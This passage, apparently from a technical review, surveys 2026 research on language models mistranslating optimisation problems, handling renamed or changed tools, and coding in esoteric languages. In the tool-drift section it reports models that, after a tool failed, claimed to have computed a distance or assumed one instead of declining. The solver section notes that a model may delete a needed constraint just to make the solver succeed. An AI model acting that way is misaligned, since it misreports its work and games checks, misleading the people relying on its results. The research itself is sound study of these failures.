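### Newer models and constraint solvers

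Those models are old, but newer ones still write valid programs for the wrong problem. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling bus drivers or choosing warehouse locations. Each model wrote a reusable program for each problem. The researchers ran the programs on 4,577 instances in all, and a separate verifier checked every solution.

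The models used three representations. In plain Python, they had to write the search themselves. With the other two, a Python library and MiniZinc (a language for stating constraints), they only described the problem, and the same solver, Google's OR-Tools, did the searching.

| Representation | Result | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | Correct, of all instances | 29.1% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
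| | Wrong, of solutions returned | 39.1% | 18.8% | 14.4% |
| OR-Tools through Python | Correct, of all instances | 43.9% | 70.2% | 71.6% |
| | Wrong, of solutions returned | 16.1% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| OR-Tools through MiniZinc | Correct, of all instances | 30.0% | 52.2% | 54.4% |
| | Wrong, of solutions returned | 11.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |

MiniZinc gave the fewest wrong solutions but also the fewest solutions overall. Wang and colleagues note that a MiniZinc program must pass type and structure checks before it can run, which removes some faults. The models also seem less proficient at writing MiniZinc, since the two OR-Tools versions use the same solver. For someone who can't check the answers, a lower error rate may matter more than getting more solutions.

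Wang and colleagues then examined the 12 problems with the most solutions that contradicted the reference version, using the programs written for OR-Tools through Python. These problems accounted for 750 of 837 such cases. They traced every one to a mistranslation of the problem text:

- In 38%, the model silently dropped one or two constraints from a long description.
- In 36%, it connected its variables to the required output format in a way the verifier read differently.
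- In 16%, it recognised a famous problem and wrote the standard version. In one example, a buyer has to visit enough markets to fill a shopping list, but the program made the buyer tour all of them.
- In 10%, it misread a special value, for instance taking a zero in the data to mean "no connection".

Ambiguous instructions explain some of the second group, so not all 750 cases show a model misunderstanding the problem. The third group is the most relevant to unfamiliar problems, because when a new problem resembles a familiar one, the model may write the program for the familiar one, and nothing in the output shows that it did.

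When the prompt also asked for an efficient program, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy with OR-Tools through Python fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. In some programs, it had added limits on the answer without proving them, which can exclude the correct solution. The accuracy of the two stronger models changed little.

### Optimisation problems

Solving an optimisation problem means finding the best decision, such as the cheapest delivery plan, within given limits. The model has to translate the description into decision variables, constraints, and an objective to maximise or minimise. Most benchmarks then compare only the final value with a reference answer.

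That comparison can miss a wrong program. Suppose a bakery has flour for 150 loaves, an oven that can bake 200, and an order for at least 100. The most it can bake is 150. A program that leaves out the oven's limit also prints 150 and gets full marks. If the bakery had flour for 250 loaves, the right answer would be 200, but the program would print 250.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SemOPT*, distinguish two kinds of failure in such programs. In a syntactic error, the code fails to run or the solver finds no feasible solution. In a semantic error, the code returns a value but doesn't represent the problem correctly. These categories overlap somewhat, since a wrongly written constraint can also leave a problem with no solution. On IndustryOR, a set of industrial problems, semantic errors were more common. Three rounds in which the model reviewed its own work fixed 66.7% of the syntactic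 errors and 21.4% of the semantic ones. The reported accuracies fit a test set of 42 problems, about half of which the model failed, so these percentages are based on perhaps two dozen failures.

The same pattern appears in hardware design, where engineers state the required behaviour of a circuit as formal assertions. *From Language to Logic* (2026) tested a system that writes these assertions from English descriptions. Using feedback from a solver, it corrected 59.3% of syntax failures. But when the solver showed that an assertion was false for the circuit, the system fully corrected only 20 of 101 specifications.

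Error messages are little help with most modelling failures. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), pure coding errors make up only 21–31% of failures. In an extreme case from the survey, on problems that combine many requirements, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs with a feasible solution 91.1% of the time, but only 0.5% of its formulations were correct. Such a low rate suggests that the model made the same few mistakes almost every time.

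The mix of errors has changed somewhat in stronger models. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimisation problems, attributes 39.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's errors to wrongly specified constraints. Implementation errors were the largest category for Gemini 3.1 Pro (34.6%) and Claude Fable 5 (32.0%). These are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show how often the models formulated a problem wrongly.

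### Why a solver's success says so little

Syntax checks and solvers, like the interpreter, work only with the program, and one that omits the mirror constraint or the oven is perfectly good Python. Let $F_q$ be the set of answers that satisfy the question's rules and $F_p$ the set that the program allows. The solver succeeds if $F_p$ is not empty. If the program drops a constraint and is otherwise right, then

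$$F_q \subseteq F_p$$

so whenever the real problem has a solution, the faulty program has one too. Leaving out a constraint can never turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. Adding a false constraint can, so "no solution" is sometimes a useful warning. But a model that keeps revising until the solver succeeds may get there by deleting the constraint that caused the trouble, whether or not it was right.

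A better check has to use information from the question that isn't already in the program. Researchers have proposed several ways to do that.

### Translating back into words

One remedy is to describe the program in words and compare the description with the original question. An accurate description of the faulty grammar program would be "any a's and b's on either side of one c". Comparing this with the three rules shows that the mirror constraint is missing.

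SAC-Opt, a 2025 method, similarly reconstructs the meaning of each part of an optimisation program and repairs the parts that don't match the description. When Zhou and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, accuracy rose from 41.4% to 74.8% on a set of complex linear problems. On IndustryOR it rose from 47.6% to 57.1%, a gain of four problems.

The comparison is the weak point when the original is in ordinary language. A language model usually has to judge whether the two descriptions match, and it may misread the question the same way twice. The check is stronger when the original is formal. *SpecLoop* (2026) starts from a hardware design, has a model describe it in words, rebuilds the design from the description, and compares the two designs with an equivalence checker. In one example, the model wrote that a circuit resets immediately, when it actually waits for the next clock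 tick. The rebuilt design behaved differently, the checker reported the mismatch, and the model corrected its description. A grammar puzzle also starts from formal rules, so a program could make part of this comparison, which isn't possible for a word problem.

### Comparing separate translations

A second remedy is to have the model translate the problem several times and check whether the programs agree. This catches slips that occur in only some translations, but not a misreading that all of them share. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in statistical terms in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, where they write that more samples reduce random variation but can leave a systematic error unchanged.

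The comparison can be exact. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the mathematical formulation a model writes with the code it writes for the same optimisation problem. A solver looks for a decision that either version allows and the other forbids, and for a pair of decisions that the two versions rank differently. If it finds neither, the two versions describe the same problem, even if they use different helper variables. The string "bacaa" would be this kind of counterexample for the two grammar programs. The method works for linear problems with exact coefficients.

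Across 3,034 problems and models of six sizes, the formulation and the code matched in 43.2% of outputs. The rest either differed or were left undecided because the check couldn't line up their variables. After automatic repair, 88.2% matched, but only 40.2% of all outputs both matched and had the right answer. The other 48% matched but had the wrong answer.

Part of the reason is that the repair builds one version from the other, so any mistake in the first version carries over to the second. Separate translations would make this less likely, though a model that drops a constraint from a long description once may well drop it again. Zhang and colleagues can also check programs directly against requirements taken from the question, but that check depends on translating the requirements correctly.

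### Checking small cases

Small cases work well for testing the grammar. The three rules generate no two-letter strings, but the pattern accepts "ac", so listing the shortest strings by hand reveals the fault immediately. The expected results have to come from the rules, because if the model works them out from its own pattern, the check will pass despite the fault.

Running a program on a small case checks much less if the correct answer isn't known. Wang and colleagues ran every program on a small instance before the main test and sent any failures back to the model. They checked only that the program ran and gave its answer in the right format, so a program with a missing constraint could pass.

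Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test programs on modified cases without knowing the exact answers. They alter a quantity in the problem, solve it again, and check whether the result changes in a way consistent with the problem text. For example, more flour should never reduce the number of loaves. If the oven's capacity drops to zero, no plan can fill the order for 100 loaves, so the solver should report no solution, but the program that left out the oven would still print 150.

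They tested their checks on 326 correct models and on versions with deliberate errors. The checks flagged none of the correct models and caught 56.1% of the main kinds of formulation error. They also caught 40.4% of the faulty versions that gave the right final value, which ordinary scoring would have passed. An earlier method flags a program if a large change in some quantity moves the result by less than 5%. In their reimplementation, it wrongly flagged 54.9% of the correct models, because many limits don't affect the best plan. In the bakery example, making the oven slightly smaller doesn't change the best plan.

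Li and Hai also work out which errors their tests can't detect. The tests miss errors involving a constraint that never affects the result in any altered case. They also miss a unit error that multiplies one quantity by a constant, unless the problem has two interchangeable items whose figures the test can swap.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on knowing what each number in the text means, for example that 200 is an upper limit. In the main test, human annotations supplied these meanings. In practice, a language model has to extract them, and when one did, many of the alarms were false. Li and Hai reviewed the flagged programs that had given the right value and traced only 23.2% of the flags to real faults. A further consistency check removed most of the remaining false alarms. For choosing among several candidate programs, the tests did about as well as a simple majority vote.

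### Why several tool turns may help with grammars

On ReasonZoo's grammar problems, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 did much better with several tool turns than with a single program, while the two smaller Qwen models did not. The following explanation is an inference because nobody has published transcripts of these runs.

A grammar puzzle presumably has exactly one solution, so the number of solutions a program finds can reveal an error even if the model doesn't know the answer. If the program finds no symbol that fits, it is too strict, and if it finds two, it is too loose. With several turns, a model can see this and rewrite the program, but in the single-program method the first output is final. A physics program gives no comparable signal, because it prints one plausible number whether the formulation is right or wrong.

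To benefit, the model has to make the program try every symbol, notice that the result is impossible, and work out which rule it mistranslated. A stronger model is more likely to do all three. Zhao and colleagues give an example of this kind of revision, in which Qwen2.5-32B-Coder solves a scheduling problem. It first got a finishing time of 4.09 seconds, inspected the output, revised the time to 3.00, and then reached the correct 2.78.

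The model may also have improved because the multi-turn prompt didn't require code, so it could fall back on written reasoning when a program failed. Or Qwen3-235B may be better at calling tools than the other models. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by allowing several runs but telling the model only whether each program ran, not what it printed. If the model gains by reading the output, most of the improvement should disappear.

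## Using a tool whose names, rules or replies have changed

Most of the programs so far were in Python, which language models use well, so the main difficulty was formulating the problem. When a tool is unfamiliar, operating it is also difficult. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro got COMSOL's interface names wrong.

Many tools are single functions that a model calls by name. One example is `search_map_coordinates`, which looks up where a place is. To use it, a model has to know six things:

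- the name, which it must write exactly
- the inputs, here the name of a place
- the effect, here a look-up in a database
- the format of the reply, here a longitude followed by a latitude
- the errors, and whether each one means it should retry, try something else or give up
- the order of use, for instance that another tool needs these coordinates to find a phone number

The prompt usually describes a tool's name, inputs and effect. The model often has to work out the rest from the tool's replies.

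A tool's names, rules and replies can change after training, because companies rename functions, retire old ones and change what an input means. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) uses the term "interface drift" for changes that leave a tool's underlying function intact. A model that reads the current description should cope with most of these changes, but training doesn't necessarily teach it to do so. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) explain why in *One Task, Many Interfaces*. If the tools keep the same names throughout training, a model that reads the descriptions and a model that only memorises the names make the same calls and earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favour reading the descriptions, and the two models behave differently only when the tools change.

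### The OpenAgent tests

Lv, Wu and colleagues made such changes one at a time in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. For their test setting, OpenAgent, they built a sandbox with 12 tools for answering questions about places in Beijing, such as how far apart two places are or what a ticket costs. They replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The main look-ups form a chain from a name to coordinates, from coordinates to a phone number, and from a phone number to a name. A question can take up to six steps.

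They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, on 6,050 questions. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for correct format. On 880 test questions with unchanged tools, which they call the closed setting, the supervised copy scored 82.3%, the reinforcement-learning copy 91.4%, and the original model 29.3%.

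The table gives each copy's accuracy in per cent at the end of training. Where Lv and colleagues repeated a test on three different tools, the figure is the average of the three.

| Change | Example | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Keyword in the call | `args` becomes `arguments` | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Format of the reply | Loose text replaces structured data | 82.2 | 90.5 |
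| Random name | `search_map_coordinates` becomes `Tool_c3d8` | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name, changed description | The ticket-price tool now gives only a service fee | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Changed rule | The multiplier for adult tickets goes from 0.5 to 0.1 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Empty reply | The tool returns nothing, but a substitute exists | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Redirection to another tool | The error message names the substitute | 57.3 | 89.1 |
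| Reversed order | A name gives a phone number, which gives coordinates | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| New subject | Medical facilities, with new names for all the tools | 59.2 | 87.8 |

These accuracies appear to cover all 880 questions, but most of the tests changed one tool that only some questions need. The effect on those questions was therefore larger than the table shows.

Both copies coped with the changes of format, but random names lowered the supervised copy's score by 17 points and the other copy's by 5. Even a small change, from `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, lowered the supervised copy's score to 66.9%, almost exactly its score when that tool had a random name. In one transcript with a slightly altered name, it called the tool by its old name, got an error, and continued with made-up coordinates.

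Both copies had more trouble when a tool kept its familiar name but its description changed. In one transcript, the coordinates tool was now described as a connectivity test that returns only the position of the Eiffel Tower. The model still called it for a different place and gave the result as its answer. The reinforcement-learning copy used the old tool much less often than the supervised copy but still lost 23 points on average, so it probably made other kinds of mistakes too.

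The ticket tool returns a discounted price, so a model asked for the original price has to divide by the changed multiplier. The copy trained with reinforcement learning applied the new rule with no loss of accuracy. In one transcript, the supervised copy received 18.8 from the tool and correctly wrote that the multiplier was now 0.1, but then calculated 18.8 / 0.1 as 94 instead of 188. Lv and colleagues interpret this as a return to the memorised 0.5, but dividing by 0.5 gives 37.6. Dividing by 0.2, the old multiplier for child tickets, gives 94, so the model may have remembered that rule, or it may have made an arithmetic error.

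Both copies did badly when a tool returned an empty reply, which gives no hint about what went wrong. With redirection, the error message names the tool to use instead. The reinforcement-learning copy usually followed this hint and kept nearly all its accuracy. The supervised copy scored only 2 points higher than with an empty reply, so it made little use of the hint. In a related test, the model got an error message that the distance tool now needed the setting `mode=3`. The reinforcement-learning copy repeated the call with the new setting. The supervised copy noted the change, made up a meaning for it, and looked up an irrelevant phone number.

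Both copies failed when the look-ups had to be made in reverse order. According to Lv and colleagues, the models often assumed the order from training, even though the descriptions gave the new one. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at reacting to a reply, but not at rebuilding a whole plan.

### Inventing an answer after a fatal error

In another test, a tool the model needed failed and no substitute existed, so the only right response was to decline to answer. The original Qwen model declined in 12.2% of cases, but in only 0.2% after supervised fine-tuning. In one transcript, the distance tool returned an error. The supervised copy wrote that it had calculated the distance and gave 10,343.2 metres as its answer. The reinforcement-learning copy wrote that the tool was unavailable, but assumed a distance of 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise". This copy sometimes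 declined, but its overall refusal rate was also low.

Lv and colleagues attribute this to training only on problems that had solutions. Refusing never earns a reward there, so guessing is always at least as good.

They attribute the other differences to the training methods. Correct demonstrations contain only replies that confirm the plan, so the supervised copy learned to carry on whatever the reply. During reinforcement learning, the model lost reward if it ignored an error. This is plausible, but the two copies also learned from different experience. Only the reinforcement-learning copy saw error codes from failed calls, so the experiment doesn't establish that reinforcement learning itself was responsible.

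Lv and colleagues also report that robustness declines as training continues, but their detailed results only partly support this. With changed descriptions, the reinforcement-learning copy kept 89% of its closed-setting accuracy early in training and 75% at the end. Its accuracy on this test still rose from 48% to 69%, because it had become much better at the task overall. With random names, the supervised copy improved in both accuracy and the share of closed-setting accuracy it kept.

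### Training on disrupted examples

The remedy that Lv and colleagues propose is to disrupt some of the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning. They altered 30% of the examples in three ways:

- They inserted an unexpected reply and showed the model the call that recovers from it.
- They inserted a fatal error and showed the model declining to answer.
- They reworded the names and descriptions of the tools.

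They then retested the supervised copy on four of the hardest changes, after the same 800 steps of training. For the first three rows below, the figures are changes in accuracy relative to the closed setting. For example, accuracy with a changed description was 40.8% on the ticket-price tool, against 82.3% with unchanged tools, so the change is

$$\frac{40.8 - 82.3}{82.3} \approx -50.4\%$$

The last row gives the percentage of unsolvable questions on which the model correctly declined.

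| Test | Ordinary training | All three disruptions | Unexpected replies only | Fatal errors only | Rewording only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed description | −50.4 | −4.1 | −30.1 | −38.9 | −14.9 |
| Redirection to another tool | −45.3 | −5.3 | −3.2 | −36.5 | −34.2 |
| Reversed order | −28.0 | −9.8 | −27.0 | −31.7 | −10.6 |
| Correct refusals | 0.2 | 99.6 | 1.7 | 99.2 | 2.1 |

Training on each disruption mainly fixed the failure it resembled. Learning to recover from an unexpected reply did not teach the model to decline when recovery was impossible. The model that declined 99.6% of unsolvable questions can't have refused many solvable ones, because its accuracy on the other tests stayed close to the baseline.

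The result for reversed order is more surprising, because rewording alone removed most of the loss even though none of the disruptions changed the order of the tools. Perhaps the model had tied its plan to particular names, and varying the names forced it to read which inputs each tool needs.

The size of these improvements is uncertain because the paper's detailed results for ordinary training give different losses: 52% rather than 28% for reversed order, and 21% to 41%, depending on the tool, rather than 45% for redirection. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The training disruptions also included redirections and fatal errors, though Lv and colleagues generated them without using the test examples. The rows for those two disruptions therefore show that a model can learn to handle a kind of disruption it has practised, which is easier than handling one it has never seen.

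All of these results come from one small model and a dozen synthetic tools. But the same patterns appeared when Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the mapping company Amap and retrained both copies of the model, so the failures weren't just a product of simulated replies. The researchers did not test the remedy on the reinforcement-learning copy.

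### Tools the model has never seen

Developers can also give a model a new tool by adding its name, description and inputs to the catalogue in the prompt, and they may hope the model will use it without further training. *WeaveAgent* (Pang, September 2026) tested this with an agent that answers questions about very large aerial and satellite images. The agent's 2-billion-parameter model was trained with only two tools, one that detects objects and one that outlines them. The test catalogue also included a third, which detects objects at any angle.

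Pang trained three versions of the agent, and none of them chose the new tool in any of the 62 cases that needed it. Two of the versions each chose correctly on 323 of the 338 questions that needed a familiar tool, so the agent had no general difficulty choosing tools. In the 62 cases that needed the new tool, one version called the familiar detector 48 times and the outlining tool 3 times, and made no call in the other 11. Some of the calls to the detector may have been useful, since it does a similar job, but an agent that compared the tools' descriptions should have chosen the new tool at least occasionally.

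Lv and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they added shortcut tools that combine two look-ups in one call. The shortcuts made up about 1% or less of calls by the copy trained with supervised fine-tuning, 4% to 15% of calls by the copy trained with reinforcement learning, and 6% to 28% of calls by the original model. Supervised fine-tuning had made the model better at the task but less likely to use the new tools.

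Pang concludes that "Tool generalization requires exposure, not registration." In *AdaReasoner*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a model doesn't always need exposure to a particular tool to use it. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can process images, to solve visual problems with tools such as ones that locate objects or draw paths. During training, they replaced the names of tools and inputs with random strings, so that `GetWeather` might become `Func_X7a2`, and had another model reword the descriptions. The model could then find out what a tool did only by reading its description.

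In the test, the tools did the same jobs as in training but had completely different definitions. On VSP, a set of spatial planning problems, the model scored 28.0 after training with fixed definitions, no better than before training. When the definitions were randomised throughout training, it scored 78.9. This is good evidence that the model can adapt to new definitions. It is weaker evidence that the model can adapt to a new task, because the demonstrations covered only jigsaw puzzles but the later reinforcement learning included planning problems.

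Two earlier models also did worse with the new definitions. On a visual search test, DeepEyes fell from 90.1 with its original tool definitions to 67.5 with new ones, and PixelReasoner fell from 84.3 to 53.4. DeepEyes almost stopped using its tool, making about one call per 50 questions.

Song and colleagues also gave the model a tool during the test that it had never seen, a program that finds the shortest path with the A* algorithm. The tool raised the score on navigation problems from 44.8 to 62.3, and 94.5% of the calls ran successfully. It was no use on problems that only asked whether a given path was safe, but the model called it anyway, and its score fell from 94.2 to 80.0. The model could work out how to call the new tool but not when it would help. Reinforcement learning with the tool available corrected this and raised the two scores to 96.3 and 99.2.

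Even the gain on navigation depended on earlier training. A version trained on examples of self-correction scored 84.3 without the path-finding tool and 55.2 with it, and only 17% of its tool calls succeeded.

The contrast with *WeaveAgent* may come from the training data. An agent trained with two fixed tool names doesn't need to read a catalogue, but it would if the names were random. The two systems also differ in size, tasks and number of tools, so this comparison can't show whether the training data is the cause.

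### Making a model treat equivalent tools alike

Tajdini and colleagues go a step further and reward consistency directly. They show the model the same request with two sets of tool names, and add a penalty if its choices differ. In simplified form, the penalty is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with neutral names such as `function_01`, and $\tilde{x}$ is the same prompt with other names. Each $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of calling each tool, with every tool matched to its renamed counterpart. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical.

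They tried this on AgentLM-7B, an older model trained on demonstrations. It shopped on a simulated website using two actions, `search` and `click`. Renaming these to `find` and `press` cut its reward from 78.9 to 5.5. After the consistency training, its reward with the new names was 76.0. But when the researchers swapped the original names, so that `search` clicked and `click` searched, its reward was zero before and after the training. They recommend translating all names into neutral ones whenever the model is in use, so that it is never given a misleading name.

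Their other experiments give a reason not to rely on reinforcement learning alone. They altered a function-calling test in several ways, such as adding a cheaper tool that does the same job as a familiar one. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the original test from 63.7% to 73.3%, but the gap in accuracy between the original and altered tests grew from 29.8 to 32.7 points. For the newer Qwen3.5-4B, the gap shrank only slightly, from 10.2 to 8.4 points.

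Training on altered tools with the consistency penalty reduced the gaps to 18.8 and 4.2 points. Most of the accuracy gain on the altered tests came from the varied tools and neutral names, since the penalty added only one or two points. Part of the remaining gap may not reflect a real fault, because in one group of tests the scoring counted the familiar tool as wrong even though the user had expressed no preference for a cheaper or faster one.

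### Larger models and unfamiliar interfaces

Larger models handle new names much better. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, on tasks that need a single tool call. Average success fell from 97.9% to 91.8% when the researchers changed tool names, made descriptions vaguer or made similar tools harder to tell apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.8% with these changes. Adding each tool's familiar name beside the new one raised GPT-5.4 mini's success from 21 to 30 out of 30 tasks.

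Altered replies were a much bigger problem. When the researchers removed, corrupted or rearranged parts of what a tool returned, or added competing information, the average success rate fell to 45.5%. Even the best of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 56.8%.

Some of those tasks were probably impossible. In the hardest group, where average success was 14.2%, the researchers had removed evidence from the replies. A human reviewer could recover at least part of the answer in 41 of 60 such cases, but in only 7 of the 20 most heavily altered ones. Leaving out the whole group raises the average for altered replies to about 56%, still far below the score for altered names.

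Models also had trouble with failures such as timeouts, where average success was 68.8%. In one example from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a model requested a bank balance and the request timed out. Instead of retrying the call, the model asked the user to provide the details again.

A coding agent's harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and returns the results, and the same model can work in different harnesses. In *FrogNano* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B solved 8.3% of coding tasks in one harness and 37.2% in another designed around tool conventions it handled more reliably. The larger MiniMax-M2.5 solved 66.5% in both. The second harness also had extra tools, so familiar conventions explain only part of the small model's gain.

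Coding agents with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared two coding models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. The number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40, partly because agents in some harnesses spent many turns without editing a file or running a new command.

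## Writing in a programming language the model hardly knows

A renamed tool still does a familiar job, but a rare programming language changes the commands, how a program stores data and sometimes even the direction in which it runs. It also makes a cleaner test than most unfamiliar problems, because the task can stay the same. If a model can add two numbers in Python but not in a language it has hardly seen, the difficulty comes from the language, not the addition. Formulating the problem is easy here, so the test mostly measures coding.

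Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, used five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles and not for practical work:

- Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change, read or print the number in the current cell.
- Befunge-98 lays a program out on a grid, and execution can run left, right, up or down.
- Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
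- Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, in which "a big big cat" stands for the number 4.

### The same program in Python and Brainfuck

This Python program reads two digits typed together, such as 34, and prints their sum:

```python
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

In Brainfuck, it becomes:

```
,>,[<+>-]++++++[<-------->-]<.
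```

The comma reads one character and stores its code number in the current cell. The arrows move one cell left or right, plus and minus change the cell by one, and the full stop prints the character whose code is in the cell. Commands in square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero.

Given the input 34, the program stores 51 and 52, the codes for "3" and "4", in neighbouring cells. The first loop adds the second number to the first cell, which then holds 103. The code for a digit is the digit plus 48, so this total includes an extra 48. The second loop removes it by subtracting 8 six times, which leaves 55, the code for "7".

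The program works only for sums below ten. Given the digits 5 and 7, it reaches 60 and prints `<`, the character with that code. To print 12, it would have to split the number into two digits, and Brainfuck has no command for division. A cell also can't hold a number above 255. One of the benchmark's easy problems, adding two integers, takes a very long program in Brainfuck because the tests include negative numbers and a sum of 1,000.

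### Near zero in every rare language

Sharma and Chopra released the benchmark in March 2026. It has the same 80 problems in every language, with 20 at each of four difficulty levels. The hardest problems include implementing classic algorithms, such as finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A solution's output has to match the expected output exactly on all six tests. The first prompt describes the language but doesn't show the tests.

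Five models tried the problems with five methods. In the first, the model worked from the problem description alone, and the second added three solved examples. In the third, the model could revise its program over up to five rounds of feedback from the interpreter. The fourth added written comments from a second model, and the fifth divided the work between a planner, a coder and a critic.

In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 each solved 79. For each rare language, the table shows the best result of any model and method, and the number of GitHub projects labelled with that language.

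| Language | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |

Every solved problem came from the easiest level. Giving the models solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Feedback from the interpreter helped more, raising the best model's total in Befunge-98 from two solved problems to nine. Adding a critic's comments brought no measurable further gain. Eight attempts at each problem without feedback raised GPT-5.4's average only from 1.5% to 2.5%, so bad luck doesn't explain the low scores.

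GPT-5.4's programs failed in different ways depending on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15% to 20% of them broke the rules of the language, while 35% to 60% ran but gave a wrong answer. The model typically recognised the right algorithm but then miscounted memory cells or sent execution in the wrong direction. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before they could run. In Shakespeare, for instance, characters spoke before the program had introduced them.

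The *EsoLang-Bench* website gives a different breakdown, in which 93.4% of Befunge-98 errors and 59.2% of Shakespeare errors occurred at runtime. Its figures may cover more models or methods. In both sources, most Brainfuck failures were semantic errors and most Unlambda failures were syntax errors.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the split to training data. They argue that models have seen enough Brainfuck and Befunge-98 to learn the syntax, but too little of the other languages. Their own project counts don't fit this explanation well. Befunge-98 was the easiest language and Whitespace the hardest, even though Befunge-98 has fewer projects.

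Whitespace may have been a special case, because the score of zero partly measures whether a model can write only invisible characters. Models kept adding visible text to their programs, such as an English introduction, even when told not to. The language is supposed to ignore visible characters, but the benchmark's interpreter rejected programs that contained them. Ignoring them might not have made these programs work, because the spaces in the English text would have counted as commands.

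It is also unclear which models produced some of the scores. Sharma and Chopra's first version, published in March, attributes the best results to GPT-5.2, while the May version attributes the same results to GPT-5.4. Two different models would be unlikely to match so closely.

### What changed in the follow-up

In June 2026, the same two researchers and a colleague published a second study of these problems. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested coding agents, meaning models that can edit files and run commands. Much else changed too:

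| | *EsoLang-Bench* | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model called directly | A model inside a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode) |
| Models | GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3 or 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 Thinking or K2.5 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5 |
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda, whose interpreter was slow |
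| Order of work | Each problem separately | All 80 in one session, with the agent's files kept throughout |
| Tools | None; the researchers' software ran the programs | Files, a shell for running commands, and the interpreter |
| Way of writing | The model writes the rare language itself | The agent may also write another program that produces it |
| Test runs | Up to five rounds of feedback | Unlimited, on inputs the agent makes up |
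| View of the six tests | Inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs, once feedback begins | Only how many passed |
| Graded attempts | Feedback stops when a program passes or the rounds run out | Up to three submissions |
| Instructions | Return only the program | Test thoroughly, and use all three submissions before giving up |
| Language guide | Documentation with worked examples | A reference card with commands, common patterns and pitfalls |
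| Limit on each run | Ten seconds | Ten million steps |

The rules of the languages may also have changed slightly. One Shakespeare program that Sharma and Chopra print as a verified solution contains the line "You are 72", which the follow-up's reference card lists as invalid.

Most of these changes help the agents, but one makes the task harder. The agents had to work out for themselves what to test, while the models in *EsoLang-Bench* could read the correct answers to the tests after their first attempt.

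### From zero to nearly perfect

These are the percentages of problems that each agent solved:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
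| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, missed one problem in 320. Across three sessions, no agent's count in any language varied by more than two problems. The Kimi row may show results for an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, because the paper's list of settings gives that model's identifier.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects, the same six agents all score between 73.0% and 79.6%, with Kimi K2.5 in the middle. Skill in a familiar language was therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent would do in the unfamiliar ones.

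Whitespace went from the hardest language to the easiest. An agent with a shell can use a short script to write its invisible characters instead of typing them. Opus built an 84-line translator before starting the first Whitespace problem, and could then work with readable commands such as "push" and "add".

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

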